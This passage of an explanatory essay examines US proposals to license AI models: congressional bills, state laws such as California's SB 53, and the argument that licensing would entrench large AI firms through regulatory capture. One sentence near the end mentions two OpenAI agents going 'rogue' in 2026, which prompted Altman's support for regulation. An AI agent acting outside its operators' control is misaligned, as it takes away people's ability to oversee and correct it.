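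Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has been the most direct advocate of requiring approval in advance. In March, he wanted Congress to ensure that "the government reviews and approves AI products before they are released", quoted in PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. That is broader than Altman's 2023 proposal, which exempted less capable models. The bill Sanders introduced, the US Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI, but would not itself set up an approval system.

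In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Marcus had asked for a Cabinet-level organisation in 2023, and the bill includes one. The ban is stricter than a licensing requirement because developers could not get an exemption by showing that their system was safe.

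States have passed laws while Congress has debated, but none of the three main state laws requires developers to get a licence or state approval before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires developers to register. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Developers that ignore these laws can face fines.

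| Measure | New agency? | Permission in advance? | Can government withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Warren bill, 2023 | Yes | Only for dominant platforms | Yes, for repeated, egregious misconduct |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | No | Must take tests, not pass them | No licence, but daily fines |
| Lieu's "kill switch" bill, 2026 | No | No | No licence, but emergency shutdown |
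| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (published summary) | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Yes | Superintelligence banned outright | Does not apply to a ban |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | An office within an existing New York department | No | No |

A Senate draft reported in September 2026 came closer to licensing than most of these. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and the draft would also override state AI laws. Blocking a model may have the same result as refusing it a licence, but a licence applicant must persuade the agency and cannot proceed while it is undecided. If the government can only block models, a company can release one unless officials find a problem and intervene in time, which would be hard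 for an understaffed agency.

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. By early December, no federal law required a licence to train or release an AI model.

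## Whether licensing would have served the large AI companies

Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody can measure whether one would have protected OpenAI and its largest rivals. On the day of the hearing, critics began predicting that it would. They usually called the danger regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

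Some scholars define regulatory capture more broadly than others. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention, so almost all successful lobbying would count. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when industry influence has brought about an outcome that goes against the public interest, which excludes cases where a company persuades a regulator to adopt a good rule.

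The debate about AI licences mixes up three different failures. A rule can shut out rivals, for instance because only Google and OpenAI can afford to comply. A regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them later. Or a regulator can be too weak to do its job, which isn't capture if it happens without industry influence. These failures would not help the large companies in the same way. A strict agency might keep newcomers out, but a weak one would let nearly everyone through. Predicting that an agency will be both exclusionary and weak means predicting that it will be strict with small firms and lenient with large ones, which is possible but much more specific than predicting "capture".

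### Warnings at the hearing

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said the agency might slow American industry enough for China to move ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, by which he meant rules that resemble greenwashing, achieve nothing and "just keep out the little players".

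*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed* (Kahn, 2023) credited Altman with the warning about regulatory capture. Altman described the problem, but in the transcript Hendrix published, the term "regulatory capture" comes from Marcus.

Hawley was worried about control rather than cost, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. Blumenthal told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" an agency without scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and his examples included the Food and Drug Administration and the IAEA, which Marcus and Altman had offered as models. He also warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger".

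### The critics and their interests

Kahn was sceptical in an article published the same day. He argued that open-source software was among the biggest competitive threats to companies selling access to their own models, and that open-source developers would struggle under a licence because they cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it. He suspected that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google would also want licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon backed something similar.

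Americans for Prosperity argued that week that compliance costs would favour large AI companies. It said licensing was easy for Altman to advocate because OpenAI was already established and had billions in support, whereas a better start-up might deliberately stay small to avoid the expense. As a free-market group, it would probably have opposed the licence whoever had proposed it. It also pointed out that four federal agencies had said the month before that they would enforce existing laws against AI companies.

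In June 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had no AI product to protect, made a more careful case in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law and that the cost of training was falling too quickly for governments to keep track. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. Their figures (384 chips for 60 days) come to between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they quoted, so the estimate assumes a price near the low end, but their argument holds across that range. They argued that licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most, while leaving thousands of applications dependent on a handful of models and exposed to the same security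 flaws.

There is some tension in this argument, because a licence that nobody can enforce won't shut out much competition. It might shut out some competitors and miss others, if law-abiding small companies gave up while reckless or foreign ones carried on. A few years could also be worth having if governments used them to prepare for the models that followed.

Other critics had more to gain from opposing licensing. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, compared AI regulation to Prohibition. "Baptists" supported Prohibition because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining the country, and "Bootleggers" supported it because they would profit from illegal sales. In his comparison, the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from competition. Andreessen's firm had just helped to put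 $50 million into Hippocratic AI, a start-up that had trained its own medical language model and might one day have needed a licence.

Yann LeCun also accused the leading laboratories of seeking regulatory capture in 2023. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models. Andrew Ng, who runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, argued that large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction partly because they would rather not compete with open source.

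Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has also made the charge of regulatory capture. But his testimony to a House committee in June 2023 did not discuss government licensing of AI developers. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), he complained that a few well-resourced organisations dominated AI and gave outsiders little access. He asked for detailed documentation of models and datasets and more money for the government's standards institute. He was still arguing for competition over consolidation in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), when Hugging Face had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

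Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of regulatory capture when it suits them. Their examples include Andreessen, Delangue and LeCun, as well as the joint testimony of Altman, Marcus and Montgomery.

### What a licence would cost

Motives aside, critics argue that a licence would cost small firms proportionally more, that large firms would shape the tests, and that the agency would depend on those firms for expertise. They conclude that the system would protect large firms more than it protected the public.

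Suppose, for illustration, that staff, testing and outside audits cost every licence holder $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 25% for a company with $20 million, which would probably close or move into another business.

A threshold like the one Altman proposed changes this almost completely. If only the most capable models need a licence, the small company pays nothing. A challenger entering the frontier must pay, but the licence adds only about 1% to the cost of a $440 million training run. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed likewise said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs". Few firms would hold back a model that expensive to save $5 million, so the worry about start-ups deliberately staying small seems exaggerated.

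But the protection might not last. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that between 2012 and 2019 it became 44 times cheaper to train an image classifier to the same standard. If the cost of training the $440 million model fell as much, a later developer could train an equally capable one for $10 million, and the same licence would add 50% to the cost. If the capability threshold stayed fixed, the licence would therefore become a serious barrier just as smaller companies became able to train models that crossed it. The agency could raise the threshold, but it would then exempt models it had once considered dangerous, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because a small company trained it cheaply. Brookings argued that licensing only the most capable models would not be enough, so a threshold that helps smaller companies compete may reduce safety.

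Delay may be a greater burden than cost. If a review takes six months, OpenAI can keep selling its existing models, while a start-up with one product and enough cash for a year may not survive the wait.

Open-weight developers would have had trouble with the licence's conditions, because they could not monitor users and cut them off as OpenAI can. A discount on the fee would not have solved this. The companies most likely to lose from Altman's scheme were therefore well-funded ones publishing models close to the frontier, especially Meta, rather than small startups. Restricting these competitors would have given OpenAI a real commercial advantage, but it might also have been justified for some models, since nobody can recall published weights.

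Booker asked Altman whether technology could still spread opportunity when so few companies controlled it. Altman answered that many different companies were building on OpenAI's models. This was a reasonable answer about access, but it didn't address competition, because those companies would be OpenAI's customers.

### Who would write the tests

The hearing gives some support to the idea that the large companies would shape the licensing criteria. Altman offered Kennedy's office a long list of dangerous capabilities to test for and names of people who could run the system. He told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said a company might want this because, if the law adopts the company's existing practices, it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

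People who understand the models have to help write the tests, and in 2023 many of them worked for the developers. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. It becomes dangerous when nobody else involved can tell whether a test is too easy. Marcus's demand for independent scientists was a sensible answer, provided the agency could find enough who did not rely on the companies for money or computing power. The companies also disagreed with one another. IBM opposed the agency that OpenAI wanted, and Meta, which had an interest in open weights, would have opposed any rule that made publishing them difficult.

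Expertise would remain a problem after the agency had written its rules. In a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel wrote that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, and warned of "informational capture", where private firms become the only judges of what regulators need to know. Graham's comparison with nuclear power is not very reassuring on this point. An expert at an advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that AI resembled the nuclear industry of the 1950s, with few credible specialists outside the industry, so officials would be especially likely to move into it.

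There are two good replies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argued that incident reports and outside audits with government oversight would let officials check companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. The auditors could still become too friendly with the developers who pay them, so the agency would need some ability to check the auditors. The other reply is that officials are ignorant partly because companies don't need a licence. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and nobody could make it disclose more. An agency that could refuse permission until a company answered its questions would be in a much better position than Congress was in 2023.

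Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A licence might give OpenAI an advantage and still prevent a catastrophe that matters far more. Without licensing, the same companies would still be large and would face fewer checks. Groups other than the AI companies might also capture the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, healthcare and media companies. If they won, the regulator would serve private interests but harm the AI companies, among others.

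### What the companies have lobbied for

If large AI companies thought strict rules would protect them from competitors, we would expect them to lobby for such rules in private as well as in public. The European evidence mostly suggests otherwise. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo of *TIME* used European Commission documents to report that OpenAI had lobbied the previous year to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. The Act is not a licensing law, so this does not directly contradict what Altman told the Senate. But a company that wanted regulation to protect it from competitors would have had less reason to ask for weaker rules.

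Smaller companies lobbied too. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the Act's requirements. Special treatment for a smaller company can also be regulatory capture, although people who talk about capture in AI rarely mean this.

The interviews are the most direct evidence of what experts feared. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews, mostly with US specialists from government, research and civil society, plus a few from Europe. They approached no one who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The lead author asked each interviewee what the companies wanted, then showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

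Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that the usual argument about barriers to entry applied. Experts identified agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in nine. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

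This is useful evidence that "capture" can mean more than a licence that shuts out rivals, but the sample was small and partly drawn from people the researchers could easily reach. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some answers. The interviews covered AI policy as a whole, at a time when Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. Companies that mainly want weak rules might still try to shape a licence in their favour once they knew they could not avoid one.

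Later studies disagree. The 2025 private governance paper said that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. *Law Proofing the Future* finds more cause for worry, because AI changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more than their regulators. AI Accountability Lab's 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, classifies the ways large AI companies influence regulation and recommends binding rules on contact between government and industry, drawing on experience with tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Such figures show that companies have access and spend heavily on it, but not whether they would use it to get a strict licence, a weak one or none. The European record and the interviews suggest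 that companies more often seek weaker rules.

### Altman's motive

Altman's later record makes it harder to believe that he wanted licensing mainly as a barrier to competitors. In 2025 he called a European-style system of prior approval "disastrous", even though OpenAI had a larger business to protect than in 2023 and so more reason to want such a barrier. A cynic could reply that the Trump administration was offering very little regulation, which suited OpenAI better than a licence.

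Altman's position changed again in 2026. In June, he urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late July, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he was supporting legislation to slow AI development, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) described the company as having "changed tack". In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate would amount to a licence if the government decided who passed, but would be much weaker if developers decided for themselves.

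OpenAI also backed a bill that would require independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September 2026, Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* called OpenAI the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on an AI law.

The simplest explanation is that Altman asked for roughly what was politically possible at the time. In 2023 he faced senators who regretted having left social media alone. In 2025 the subject was competition with China, and Fortune described his audience as "largely friendly and deferential". By the autumn of 2026, people were frightened again. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi saw the 2025 testimony as the end of a pivot to "opposing all meaningful regulation". That judgment turned out to be premature.

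None of this means that Altman's fears in 2023 were feigned. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and long before it had a product to protect, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal read that remark out at the hearing. Marcus, who was no ally of the company, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting beside him. Altman also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which makes simple greed a less likely motive, though a chief executive can want a company to win for other reasons.

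A person can sincerely hold a belief that also benefits them. R Street Institute, a think tank, notes in its account of Bruce Yandle's original "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory that such alliances need not be cynical, and the same executive could be a bit of both. Whether a licence kept dangerous models off the market or did harm would depend on its design, not on Altman's motives. Likewise, Andreessen's investments do not make him wrong about cartels. Motives are more useful as a reason to check details such as OpenAI's offer to supply the tests, where a small change could favour the company and few outsiders would notice.
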